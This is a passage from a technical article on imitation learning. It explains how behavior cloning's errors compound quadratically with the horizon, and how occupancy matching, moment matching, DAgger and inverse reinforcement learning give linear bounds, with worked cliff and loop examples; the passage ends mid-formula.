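# Distribution Matching and Inverse Reinforcement Learning as Remedies for Compounding Errors in Imitation

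## Imitation, behavior cloning and errors that compound

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person driving a car, a planning program playing a video game, or the people who wrote a large body of text. Researchers use imitation when a skill is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

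Behavior cloning, the simplest method, applies ordinary supervised learning to the recordings to predict what the expert did in each situation. Its well-known weakness is that errors compound. The learner's actions affect what it sees next, so one mistake can take it into a situation that the recordings do not contain, where another mistake is more likely. One family of remedies trains the learner until the actions it takes and the situations it reaches have the same distribution as the expert's.

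### The decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step t, from 1 up to a horizon T, the world is in a state s_t and the learner chooses an action a_t. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function r assigns a number to the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a car, the state might be the view of the road, the action a steering angle, and the reward 1 for every step on which the car stays on the road. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the total reward for an episode is at most T.

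A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. Running it from start to finish produces a trajectory of states and actions, and J(π) is the total reward that π earns on average.

If the learner can see the reward, it can learn by trial and error, which is reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods do this in a direct way. They run the current policy, collect the trajectories, and shift the policy's parameters θ in the direction given by the average of

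Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · (r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T).

The gradient term is the change in θ that makes action a_t more probable, and the sum of later rewards sets how strongly to apply it. The method doesn't require knowing the transition rule, but it needs a reward and a fresh batch of rollouts (trajectories the learner itself generates) after each change to the policy.

In imitation the reward exists but the learner never sees it. All it has is n demonstrations, which are trajectories recorded from an expert policy π_E. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call the quantity it should make small the imitation gap:

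J(π_E) − J(π).

The expert need not be optimal, because the gap is between the learner and this expert, not the best possible policy. Since the reward is unknown, a guarantee has to hold for every reward function within the allowed range.

### Behavior cloning and its loss

Behavior cloning cuts the demonstrations into pairs of state and action and picks, from some class of policies, the one that minimizes the log loss

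Σ_i Σ_t log [1 / π(a_t^i | s_t^i)],

where i runs over the n demonstrations. A policy that gave the expert's action probability 1 pays nothing for that step. At probability 0.5 it pays 0.69, at 0.01 it pays 4.6, and the price goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that language models train on the same objective. There the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one.

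What the log loss measures becomes clearer with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The KL divergence from p to q is the average extra log loss that a forecaster who believes q incurs when the truth is p. It is zero only if p and q are equal, and it is not symmetric. With unlimited data, behavior cloning therefore minimizes the KL divergence from the expert's distribution over actions to the learner's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

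Total variation distance is a second measure, and it is more convenient for questions about reward. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between any event's probability under p and its probability under q. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its averages under p and q differ by at most the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

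Minimizing the summed log loss also fits the expert's distribution over whole trajectories by maximum likelihood, as Foster and colleagues observe. This is because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for every policy. Cloning therefore already matches a distribution, in a sense, but it computes the fit using only the expert's trajectories and none of the learner's.

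### How the errors compound

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how this omission affects a learner steering a car in a racing game. The learner maps the screen image to a steering angle, and the car soon leaves the road. Neither underfitting nor overfitting explains the failure. A simple linear predictor is good enough to reproduce the driver's steering, and its error on held-out images is close to its error on the training images. Even with more data, the cloned driver still fails three or four times a lap.

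Any learned predictor makes small errors. When one of them steers the car slightly off the center of the road, the screen looks unlike most of the images from the human's driving. The next prediction is worse, and the car drifts toward the edge, where the human almost never drove. *Physical AI* makes the general point that a low imitation error does not guarantee a robot's success in use, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot will meet.

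Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Take an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state. Suppose that the learner, placed in the states the expert visits, chooses a different action with probability ε, averaged over the T steps. Then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ εT².

The shortest proof follows an argument by Syed and Schapire in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. The expert acts, and at each step we check whether the learner would have chosen the same action. The probabilities of disagreement at each step sum to εT, so the chance of at least one disagreement in the episode is at most εT. The learner takes the same actions and earns the same rewards as the expert unless they disagree, in which case it loses at most T. Its expected loss relative to the expert is therefore at most εT × T = εT².

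*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives in full a longer proof that also covers stochastic experts. In that proof, ε is the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's action distributions, still averaged over the expert's states.

1. Let π^τ be the policy that follows the expert up to and including step τ and the learner after that. Then π^T is the expert and π^0 is the learner.
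2. The imitation gap is the sum, over τ from 1 to T, of the differences J(π^τ) − J(π^{τ−1}).
3. The two policies in each difference share their first τ − 1 steps, so they arrive at step τ with the same distribution of states, namely the expert's. After step τ both continue with the learner. They differ in a single choice.
4. From step τ on, the total reward lies between 0 and T − τ + 1. The difference is therefore at most T − τ + 1 times the average total variation distance at step τ.
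5. Replace T − τ + 1 by T, which is never smaller, and sum. The distances add up to εT, and the total is at most εT².

The bound has a factor of T² because the learner can err at any of the T steps, and an error can affect every step that remains. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in step 4 is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound.

### A cliff

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the bound with a folklore example in which the expert walks along a cliff. A single wrong action sends the walker over the edge, with no way back up.

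Let the learner err with probability 0.001 at each step, and count as lost the step on which it errs and every step after it. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^{t−1}, and it costs T − t + 1 steps, so the expected loss is

Σ_t ε(1 − ε)^{t−1}(T − t + 1).

| Horizon T | Chance of a fall | Average steps lost per fall | Expected steps lost | Expected loss if each error cost one step | Bound εT² |
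|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 51 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 104 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 583 | 368 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 steps to 200 nearly doubles the chance of a fall and doubles the number of steps lost to a fall, so the expected loss nearly quadruples. The growth slows at longer horizons because nobody can lose more than T steps, and the bound stops being informative once ε reaches 1/T.

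In the same cliff example, the expected loss can also reach the bound. If the learner's error probability is 0.1 at the first step and zero afterwards, its average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001, but it now has a one in ten chance of losing all 100 steps. Its expected loss is therefore 10, which equals εT².

Mistakes can grow this quickly even when the learner can recover from them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which the learner trains with the correct previous output as its input but has to use its own at test time. One mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it, and the expected number of wrong outputs is T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^{T+1}]/(4ε) + 1/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 4.7, only slightly better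 than in the cliff example.

The quadratic bound gives only the worst case for a policy with error rate ε, and it doesn't establish what error rate cloning will reach from given demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues note that cloning from a single expert trajectory has an imitation gap of exactly zero on the example Ross and Bagnell built to show quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues found that cloning with the log loss can avoid quadratic growth under conditions that many practical policies meet.

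In robot control the bound can be too optimistic. It treats ε as the probability of choosing a different action, which makes sense for a handful of discrete choices. A motor command is a real number, and a learner will practically never hit the expert's value exactly. What stays small is the size of the deviation, and physical dynamics can magnify a deviation at every step. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy can satisfy a standard bound on its supervised error and still see that error grow as 2^T. (Action chunking means committing to several actions at a time, which leaves the policy fewer decisions to get wrong.)

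### Two ways out

One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states that the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner visited, and the learner trains again on these labels together with all the earlier ones. Bagnell reports that in the racing game, DAgger quickly reduced failures to nearly zero per lap, while plain cloning still had three or four per lap with the same number of labeled examples.

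The guarantee comes from reversing the order in the earlier proof, so that the learner acts first and the expert then takes over. A wrong action now adds only the loss the expert incurs while recovering from it. If that loss is never more than u, the gap is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own states. If a car has drifted only a little, u is small and the gap grows at most in proportion to the horizon. At the cliff even the expert cannot recover, so u is about T and the bound is quadratic again.

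*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still lists DAgger as a standard method against compounding errors. It requires an expert who stays available and can judge the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. This is often expensive and sometimes impossible, for instance when the demonstrations are texts whose authors can no longer be consulted.

The alternative is to match the expert's distribution without querying the expert again. The learner runs its own policy, compares the resulting trajectories with the expert's recorded ones, and adjusts the policy until the two agree in state–action occupancy, the share of time spent in each state taking each action. Unlike cloning, this requires an environment or a simulator to act in, but no one has to specify the right action at the edge of the road. The learner is penalized for time spent there because the expert spent none,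 and it has to discover for itself how to stay away.

In the 100-step cliff example, cloning's error rate in the expert's states is only 0.001, but comparing occupancies shows that the learner spends 4.9% of its time going over the edge or lying at the bottom, where the expert never is.

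## State–action occupancy and what it means to match it

To define state–action occupancy exactly, take an episode of T steps and let d_t(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps these as T separate distributions, one per step. Their average,

d_π(s, a) = (1/T) Σ_t d_t(s, a),

is the share of time that policy π spends in s taking a. Summing d_π(s, a) over the actions gives the state occupancy d_π(s).

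Much of the literature deals with tasks that have no fixed end. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, define the occupancy of such a task as the expected discounted number of visits,

x(s, a) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. The entries of x add up to 1/(1 − γ), which plays the part of the horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Multiplying x by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution again.

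### Which occupancies are possible

Not every distribution over states and actions is the occupancy of some policy, because the environment decides where each action leads. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, write out the conditions for a fixed horizon. No entry may be negative, the state probabilities at step 1 must equal the starting distribution, and at every later step

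Σ_a d_t(s, a) = Σ_{s',a'} P(s | s', a') · d_{t−1}(s', a').

The left side is the probability of being in s at step t, and the right side is the probability of arriving there from the step before. These equations are known as flow constraints. On the cliff they rule out a learner that steps off once in a thousand steps and yet spends no time at the bottom, since whatever goes over the edge at one step is at the bottom for all the steps that follow. The discounted version, with α for the starting distribution, is

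Σ_a x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s | s', a') · x(s', a').

The converse also holds. Syed and colleagues prove that any non-negative x satisfying the discounted constraints is the occupancy of a Markov policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Division recovers the policy:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a'} x(s, a').

To see why, let π be the policy that this division produces. Both x and the true occupancy of π solve the same linear equations, in which each entry equals π(a | s) times the right side of the flow constraint. The difference between any two solutions must stay the same when it is carried through one step of the process and multiplied by γ. Since this shrinks any nonzero difference, the difference must be zero, and x is the true occupancy.

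Occupancies and Markov policies therefore correspond one to one, except in states that the policy never visits. In those states, recovering the policy from the occupancy means dividing zero by zero, so the policy can be anything (*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, 2024). For example, the expert's occupancy on the cliff doesn't determine what to do at the bottom. This doesn't harm a learner that matches the occupancy exactly, because it never gets there. With a fixed horizon, the right action may also depend on the step, so Kalagarla and colleagues recover a separate policy from each d_t. The averaged occupancy doesn't preserve this dependence unless the state includes the step number.

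Giving a policy memory doesn't enlarge the set of possible occupancies. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove under mild conditions that every policy with memory has the same occupancy as some Markov (memoryless) policy. Syed and colleagues had shown a similar result for mixtures, in which a random draw at the start selects one of several policies for the whole episode. The equivalent Markov policy averages the action probabilities of the mixed policies, weighting each by the time it spends in the state. Demonstrations for imitation often come from several people with different habits, and a single Markov policy can still reproduce their pooled occupancy.

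### Reward is linear in occupancy

A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of its occupancy:

J(π) = T Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a) · r(s, a).

Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same reward under every reward function of state and action. If the occupancies differ, the imitation gap is

J(π_E) − J(π) = T Σ_{s,a} [d_E(s, a) − d_π(s, a)] · r(s, a) ≤ T · TV(d_E, d_π),

where d_E is the expert's occupancy and TV is total variation distance, which limits how far the two averages of r can differ.

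The bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the reward. If r is 1 on state–action pairs the expert visits more often than the learner and 0 elsewhere, the gap equals T · TV(d_E, d_π). The total variation distance between occupancies, called the occupancy error below, is thus the worst possible loss per step. Any mismatch makes the learner do worse than the expert under some reward function, though perhaps not under the true one.

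### The cliff learner's two errors

The cliff learner from the previous section errs with probability 0.001 at each step on the path. Its occupancy error is the fraction of steps it loses.

| Horizon T | Error rate in the expert's states | Occupancy error | T × occupancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.094 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.368 | 368 |

The last column equals the expected loss, so the linear bound holds with equality. The loss still grows quadratically because the occupancy error itself grows with the number of steps. Between 100 and 200 steps, the error nearly doubles, so the loss nearly quadruples.

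Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, show where each factor of the horizon comes from in the discounted setting. If ε is again the average total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in the expert's states, the two occupancies are at most ε/(1 − γ) apart, because an early error can affect all the later states. The lost reward is at most the occupancy error times another factor of 1/(1 − γ) and a constant for the range of the reward. A bound for cloning is stated in terms of ε, so it includes both factors, while a bound for matching is stated in terms of the occupancy error and includes only the second.

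Comparing εT² with εT is therefore misleading if ε is treated as the same number in both. To keep its occupancy error at 0.049 over 200 steps, the cliff learner would have to halve its error rate to about 0.0005. Its expected loss would then be 9.8, twice the loss at 100 steps, consistent with the bound's linear growth. Swamy and colleagues make the related point that methods that detect differences in the states visited solve a harder matching problem in return for a stronger guarantee.

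### The state part and the action part

An occupancy is a product, d(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s), so the logarithm in the KL divergence splits into two terms:

KL(d_E(s, a) ‖ d_π(s, a)) = KL(d_E(s) ‖ d_π(s)) + Σ_s d_E(s) · KL(π_E(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)).

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this split to compare cloning with occupancy matching. Cloning minimizes the second term but not the first, which is the mismatch in states.

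For the cliff learner, with a separate state for each position on the path, the action part is 0.001 at every horizon T. The state part is (T − 1)/2 times as large, about 0.050 at 100 steps and 0.100 at 200.

Cloning limits the state part, but only loosely. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) prove in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that the divergence between two policies' occupancies is never larger than the divergence between their distributions over whole trajectories. For the KL divergence and a Markov expert, the trajectory divergence is T times the action part, because the transition probabilities cancel. The state part is therefore at most T − 1 times the action part. If the action part reaches zero, so does the state part, so a learner that can copy the expert perfectly gains nothing from also matching states.

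The state part matters when the learner can't eliminate all error, because it distinguishes harmful errors from harmless ones. Suppose a 100-step walk starts at a cliff edge, where a wrong step means a fall, and continues across a meadow, where a wrong step affects only that step. One learner errs with probability 0.1 at the edge and never again. Another errs with probability 0.1 at a single point in the meadow and nowhere else. Their cloning losses are equal, but the occupancy error is 0.1 for the first and 0.001 for the second.

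In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) tested how much matching states matters in practice. The adversarial methods that had outperformed cloning matched states, but they also used a different divergence. To separate the two effects, they built a method that uses the same KL divergence as cloning, from expert to learner, but applies it to states and actions together. They compared this method with cloning and an existing adversarial method on simulated control tasks, varying the number of demonstrations, and concluded that matching states accounted for most of the advantage. They had expected this because the reward in common tasks depends more on the state than on the action. The finding may carry over less well to tasks where the reward depends mainly on the action.

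### Actions, states, occupancies and trajectories

Work on imitation uses "distribution matching" for several goals. The 100-step cliff walk shows how they differ if we add one detail. Half of the demonstrators carry a walking stick in the left hand for the whole walk, and half carry it in the right. Each action includes a choice of hand, but the state records only the walker's position. The table gives each learner's total variation distance from the pooled demonstrators. The distances for actions, states and occupancy are averaged over the steps.

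| Learner | Actions in the expert's states | States alone | State–action occupancy | Whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the left hand | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Picks a hand at random at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 | Almost 1 |
| Picks a hand at the start and keeps it, but steps off with probability 0.001 at each step | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.095 |

The left-handed walker matches the states perfectly, which is enough if the reward depends only on position. Matching states also doesn't require recorded actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues used state matching to train a simulated arm to push objects, using target distributions they specified manually instead of demonstrations or a reward function. But if the reward depends on which hand is used, the left-handed walker can lose up to half the reward.

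The walker that keeps changing hands matches the occupancy and earns the same reward as the demonstrators under any reward function of position and action. It almost never produces a trajectory that a demonstrator would, since no demonstrator changes hands. A judge who values consistency would notice the switching, but no sum of single-step rewards can express consistency, because it is a property of the whole walk. Adding the stick's current hand to the state would remove the discrepancy. The discrepancy also disappears whenever the state contains the full history, as in text generation, where Wulfmeier and colleagues define the state as all the tokens so far.

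Ke and colleagues think an imitator should ideally match the expert's trajectory distribution. They settle for matching state–action occupancy because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon, so estimating their distribution takes too many samples.

### Fixed error and fixed data

The same difficulty affects occupancy in a milder form. The learner has only n recordings, whose occupancy differs from the expert's by chance, so even reproducing them perfectly leaves an error that further training cannot remove.

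Suppose a driver chooses one of two lanes by a fair coin toss and stays in it for 100 steps. Ten recordings might show seven drives in the left lane, and a split at least that uneven comes up about a third of the time. A learner that copies the 7–3 split has an occupancy error of 0.2. If each step in the right lane earns a reward of 1 and the left lane earns nothing, the expert averages 50 and the learner 30, a gap of 20. With 200-step drives and the same split, the error stays at 0.2 but the gap doubles to 40. In this task, the gap grows linearly with the horizon whether the data or the occupancy error is held fixed.

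If the driver instead tosses the coin at every step, and the state records every lane chosen so far, there are 1,024 equally likely states after ten choices. Ten recordings reach at most ten of them. Even if a learner reproduces the recorded occupancy exactly, its state distribution at that step is at least 0.99 from the expert's in total variation. With a fixed set of recordings, the occupancy error grows with the horizon. The bound T · TV(d_E, d_π) still holds, but it doesn't prevent this growth.

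Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue against matching occupancies exactly. In a large environment, the recordings miss most state–action pairs, and exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting any of the missing pairs, including many that the expert would have visited. Their method, GAIL, instead uses a smooth penalty on differences between the occupancies.

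Xu and colleagues caution that their linear bound for GAIL does not mean GAIL is better than cloning overall. On three simulated locomotion tasks, with only three expert trajectories, cloning fell behind GAIL as the effective horizon grew. With many demonstrations, cloning was competitive because its error was so small that it stayed small even when multiplied by the squared horizon.

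## Moment matching and the linear error bound

The bound T · TV(d_E, d_π) holds for every reward function, including many that nobody would use to judge the task, such as one that scores a driver by whether the steering angle is an odd number of degrees. If we can narrow down which rewards might matter, the learner has less to match.

For a function f of state and action, the moment of f under a policy π is the expected total of f over an episode, E_π[Σ_t f(s_t, a_t)]. Moment matching makes the learner's moment equal to the expert's for every f in a chosen class F. If the true reward belongs to F, perfect matching reduces the imitation gap to zero without requiring the learner to identify the true reward.

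The lecture notes *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggest a class for driving that includes the distance to the nearest car, the distance to the center of the lane and the speed relative to the limit. The designer has to list the criteria but doesn't have to decide how many inches of clearance are worth arriving five minutes earlier. A learner that matches the expert on each criterion also matches the expert on every weighted sum of the criteria.

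The size of F determines how demanding the match is. If F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, the largest per-step difference between the expert's and learner's moments is the total variation distance between their occupancies.

### Three kinds of moments

Swamy and colleagues distinguish three kinds of moments that a learner can match. Each has a payoff U(π, f), the average per-step difference between expert and learner as measured by f. The versions below keep rewards between 0 and 1. Swamy and colleagues also allow negative rewards, which changes the bounds only by constant factors.

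Reward moments compare what the two policies collect on their own trajectories:

U_1(π, f) = (1/T) · (E_E[Σ_t f(s_t, a_t)] − E_π[Σ_t f(s_t, a_t)]),

where E_E is the average over the expert's trajectories. The recordings supply the expert's half, and the learner needs rollouts for its own half.

The other two kinds use action values. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the total reward to expect from now on if the next action is a and policy π makes all later choices. (To keep the formulas short, let the state include the step number.) The performance difference lemma writes the imitation gap in terms of action values. The earlier proof of cloning's quadratic bound swapped the expert for the learner one step at a time, and each swap changes the expected total by a difference in action values. Adding these up gives

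J(π_E) − J(π) = E_E[Σ_t (Q^π(s_t, a_t) − E_{a∼π(s_t)} Q^π(s_t, a))].

This is an equality, and all the states in it come from the expert. Action values can be as large as T, so dividing them by T gives functions between 0 and 1 and the payoff

U_2(π, f) = (1/T) · E_E[Σ_t (f(s_t, a_t) − E_{a∼π(s_t)} f(s_t, a))].

Swamy and colleagues call these off-policy Q (off-Q) moments. A learner can compute U_2 from the recordings alone, but the class of functions f must contain the action values of every policy the learner might adopt, under every candidate reward. The class therefore has to capture how the environment responds to actions. Behavior cloning is an off-Q method. If f can be any function with values between 0 and 1, the largest U_2 is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in the expert's states, which is the ε in cloning's quadratic bound.

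On-policy Q moments, or on-Q, reverse the order, so that the learner acts first and the expert takes over:

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_π[Σ_t (E_{a∼π_E(s_t)} Q^E(s_t, a) − Q^E(s_t, a_t))].

The states now come from the learner's rollouts, and Q^E is the expert's action value. Someone has to ask the expert what it would do in those states, as DAgger does. The natural scale is no longer T but the recoverability κ, the largest value of

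|Q^E(s, a) − E_{a'∼π_E(s)} Q^E(s, a')|

over all states, actions and rewards in the class. It measures how much a single forced action can change the expert's total. Dividing Q^E by κ gives the functions f for the payoff

U_3(π, f) = (1/T) · E_π[Σ_t (E_{a∼π_E(s_t)} f(s_t, a) − f(s_t, a_t))].

### The three bounds

Let the matching error ε be the largest payoff that any function in the class achieves against the learner's final policy. For reward moments, the bound takes three lines:

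J(π_E) − J(π) = T · U_1(π, r)

≤ T · max_{f∈F} U_1(π, f)

≤ εT.

The first line restates the definition of the gap. The second holds because the true reward r is in F, so the maximum is at least the value at r. The third is the definition of ε.

The off-Q and on-Q bounds follow in the same way from the performance difference lemma, except that the Q-function is divided by a scale factor, T or κ, which then multiplies the gap. The gap is T² · U_2(π, Q^π/T) ≤ εT² in the off-Q case and κT · U_3(π, Q^E/κ) ≤ εκT in the on-Q case. Swamy and colleagues also construct tasks to show how large the gap can get.

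| Moments | Learner needs rollouts | Expert must answer queries | Upper bound (order) | Lower bound in the worst case (order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | No | εT | εT |
| Off-Q | No | No | εT² | εT² |
| On-Q | Yes | Yes | εκT | εT |

The rows use the same symbol for three different errors. Suppose the 100-step cliff walker steps off with probability 0.1 at the first step and never errs again, and the class contains only the reward of 1 per step on the path. The walker's expected loss is then 10. Its error in reward moments is 0.1, because it loses a tenth of its steps on average. Its error in off-Q and on-Q moments is only 0.001, because they average the 0.1 chance of a wrong action over 100 steps. Since κ is 100 here, the three bounds are 0.1 × 100, 0.001 × 100² and 0.001 × 100 × 100, which all equal 10.

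The cliff therefore attains every upper bound in the table, including εκT, for which Swamy and colleagues prove only the weaker lower bound. The advantage of reward moments is that the training signal includes the whole fall, not only the one wrong step.

### The loop

The extra signal makes more difference when the expert can recover. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with LOOP, a task they borrow from Ross and colleagues. The expert stays in a home state that gives a reward of 1 per step. A wrong action leads to another state, which gives no reward and appears in no demonstration.

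Wang and colleagues compare two learners on a version of this task. Both take the wrong action at home with probability ε. After leaving home, one learner returns immediately and the other never returns. Starting from home with ε = 0.001, they lose the following number of steps on average.

| Horizon T | Learner that returns | Learner that stays away |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.6 |

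The two learners have exactly the same cloning loss because they differ only in a state that never appears in the recordings. But the performance loss grows like εT for the learner that returns home and like εT² for the one that stays away. A method that uses only the recordings cannot tell them apart, so any guarantee it offers has to cover the learner that stays away. Reward moments distinguish the two once they run, because they spend different shares of their time away from home. With on-Q moments, the expert supplies the missing instruction to go back.

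### Recoverability

In the loop, κ is 1 under the reward for being at home, since the expert needs one step to return. At the cliff it is T. (The name is slightly awkward, because a larger κ means that recovery is harder.)

Recoverability goes back to the constant u in the analysis of DAgger, which covers only the states the learner visits. Ross and colleagues point out that u stays bounded as the horizon grows if the expert, after a mistake, soon returns to roughly the distribution of states it would have been in without the mistake. Swamy and colleagues add that recoverability depends on the class of rewards as well as on the expert. Suppose a car clips a curb and is back in its lane two seconds later. If the class contains only rewards for lane position and speed, κ is small. If it also contains a reward that is permanently lost once the car touches a curb, κ is of order T.

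The linear bound for reward matching holds however large κ is, but Swamy and colleagues prove that on some unrecoverable tasks an action-error rate of ε leads to a performance gap on the order of εT², whatever feedback the learner had in training. To keep its matching error constant on these tasks, the learner has to halve its action-error rate whenever the horizon doubles, as in the cliff example.

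### Imitation as a game

The maximum over F in the proof suggests how to train the policy. Swamy and colleagues treat imitation as a game between a policy player, who picks π to make the payoff small, and a critic, who picks f to make it large:

min_π max_{f∈F} U(π, f).

The game is zero-sum. The comparison with the expert is essential because, as Wang and colleagues note, a critic that looked only for a reward under which the expert is optimal could pick a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal.

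At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. In practice the players only get close. A pair (π̂, f̂) is an ε-approximate equilibrium if

max_f U(π̂, f) − ε/2 ≤ U(π̂, f̂) ≤ min_π U(π, f̂) + ε/2.

Suppose the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. The expert's policy has a payoff of 0 against any critic, so the minimum on the right is at most 0. Therefore, max_f U(π̂, f) is at most ε, as the linear bound requires.

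To find such a pair, the policy player can use a no-regret algorithm, which over many rounds does nearly as well on average as the best fixed policy in hindsight. In each round, the critic picks the function that shows the largest gap between the current policy and the expert. The expert's policy would have scored 0 in every round, so the learner's average payoff is at most some small δ. At least one of the learner's policies did no worse than this average, and because the critic chose the worst function against that policy, the policy's matching error is at most δ. GAIL is a practical method of this type. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods swap the roles, so the critic changes gradually and the policy player solves a full reinforcement learning problem in each round.

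### The argument for the linear bound

The claim that matching reward moments avoids compounding errors rests on four premises:

1. The true reward belongs to the class F.
2. The learner solves the game to accuracy ε.
3. The learner can run its own policy in the environment.
4. The demonstrations determine the expert's moments well enough.

If all four premises hold, the imitation gap is at most εT. The proof is short enough that a mistake would be easy to see, so any objection has to be to one of the premises.

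### A reward outside the class

A learner can match every moment in F and still fail on a criterion that F omits. If F for a driving task includes lane position and speed but not distance to pedestrians, the bound does not limit how close the car comes to pedestrians. Adding functions to F reduces this risk, but in the limit the learner must again match the entire occupancy from a few recordings.

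If F omits the true reward but contains a function within η of it for every state and action, the extra loss is at most 2ηT, which is still linear in the horizon. The designer can also use knowledge of the task to choose moments. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone whose expert swerved around trees, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Cloning with a squared-error loss averaged the two and flew into the tree, and DAgger did the same despite the expert's corrections. A method that matched on-Q moments got much farther into the forest. Its moments included a crash warning and the size of the change in heading, so it learned to turn sharply in either direction when the warning was on.

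The best reply is that cloning needs a similar assumption about policies. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that a small reward class can be enough to match the demonstrator's reward even where cloning the demonstrator is impossible. For example, a demonstrator might choose among thousands of correct answers by an unpredictable rule. A learner can't infer that rule from a few examples, but it may still learn what makes an answer correct. The assumption about rewards is therefore reasonable for tasks whose criteria people can list, but weak where they can't say what they value.

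### A game that is hard to solve

Swamy and colleagues describe a "hidden cost" of reward matching. In a tree where each of T steps offers two branches and the expert always goes right, a learner matching off-Q moments makes one choice at each recorded state, but a learner matching reward moments has to search over whole paths, of which there are more than a million after 20 steps. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic makes this worse because it can put a spurious reward on any leaf of the tree, which the policy player then has to find.

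Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, the number of interactions grows exponentially with the horizon. Since the learner only has to do as well as the expert, they show that the search can start from states in the demonstrations. This makes the number of interactions per round polynomial, but the worst-case gap becomes quadratic again. Their practical method mixes starts from expert states with ordinary starts. It was faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks, but it doesn't fully guarantee both a polynomial number of interactions and a linear gap.

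The equilibrium argument assumed that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. If it does not, ε may remain large even with unlimited computation. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the example of a self-driving car that cannot recognize the hand gestures a human driver responds to at an intersection. In such cases, no policy in the class has a payoff of 0 against every critic, and ε cannot fall below the lowest value that a policy in the class can achieve.

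This is also where interaction is most useful. A learner that must make some mistakes needs to find out which ones do the most harm, and it can't learn this from more recordings of a flawless expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that a gap linear in the horizon is still statistically possible, up to the distance between the expert's occupancy and the closest one the learner can achieve. Their method compares every pair of policies, which is infeasible for neural networks. They also show that without further structure, no method can guarantee success with a number of queries polynomial in the horizon, even if the expert reports its action values on request.

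The structure they propose is policy completeness. Its error, ε_Π, is the most that could be gained in the expert's states by choosing freely among all actions instead of using the best policy in the class, for the worst current policy and reward. With unlimited demonstrations, and with the true reward in F, their algorithm satisfies

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T · ε_Π + T² · ε_RL + T · √(ln|F| / K),

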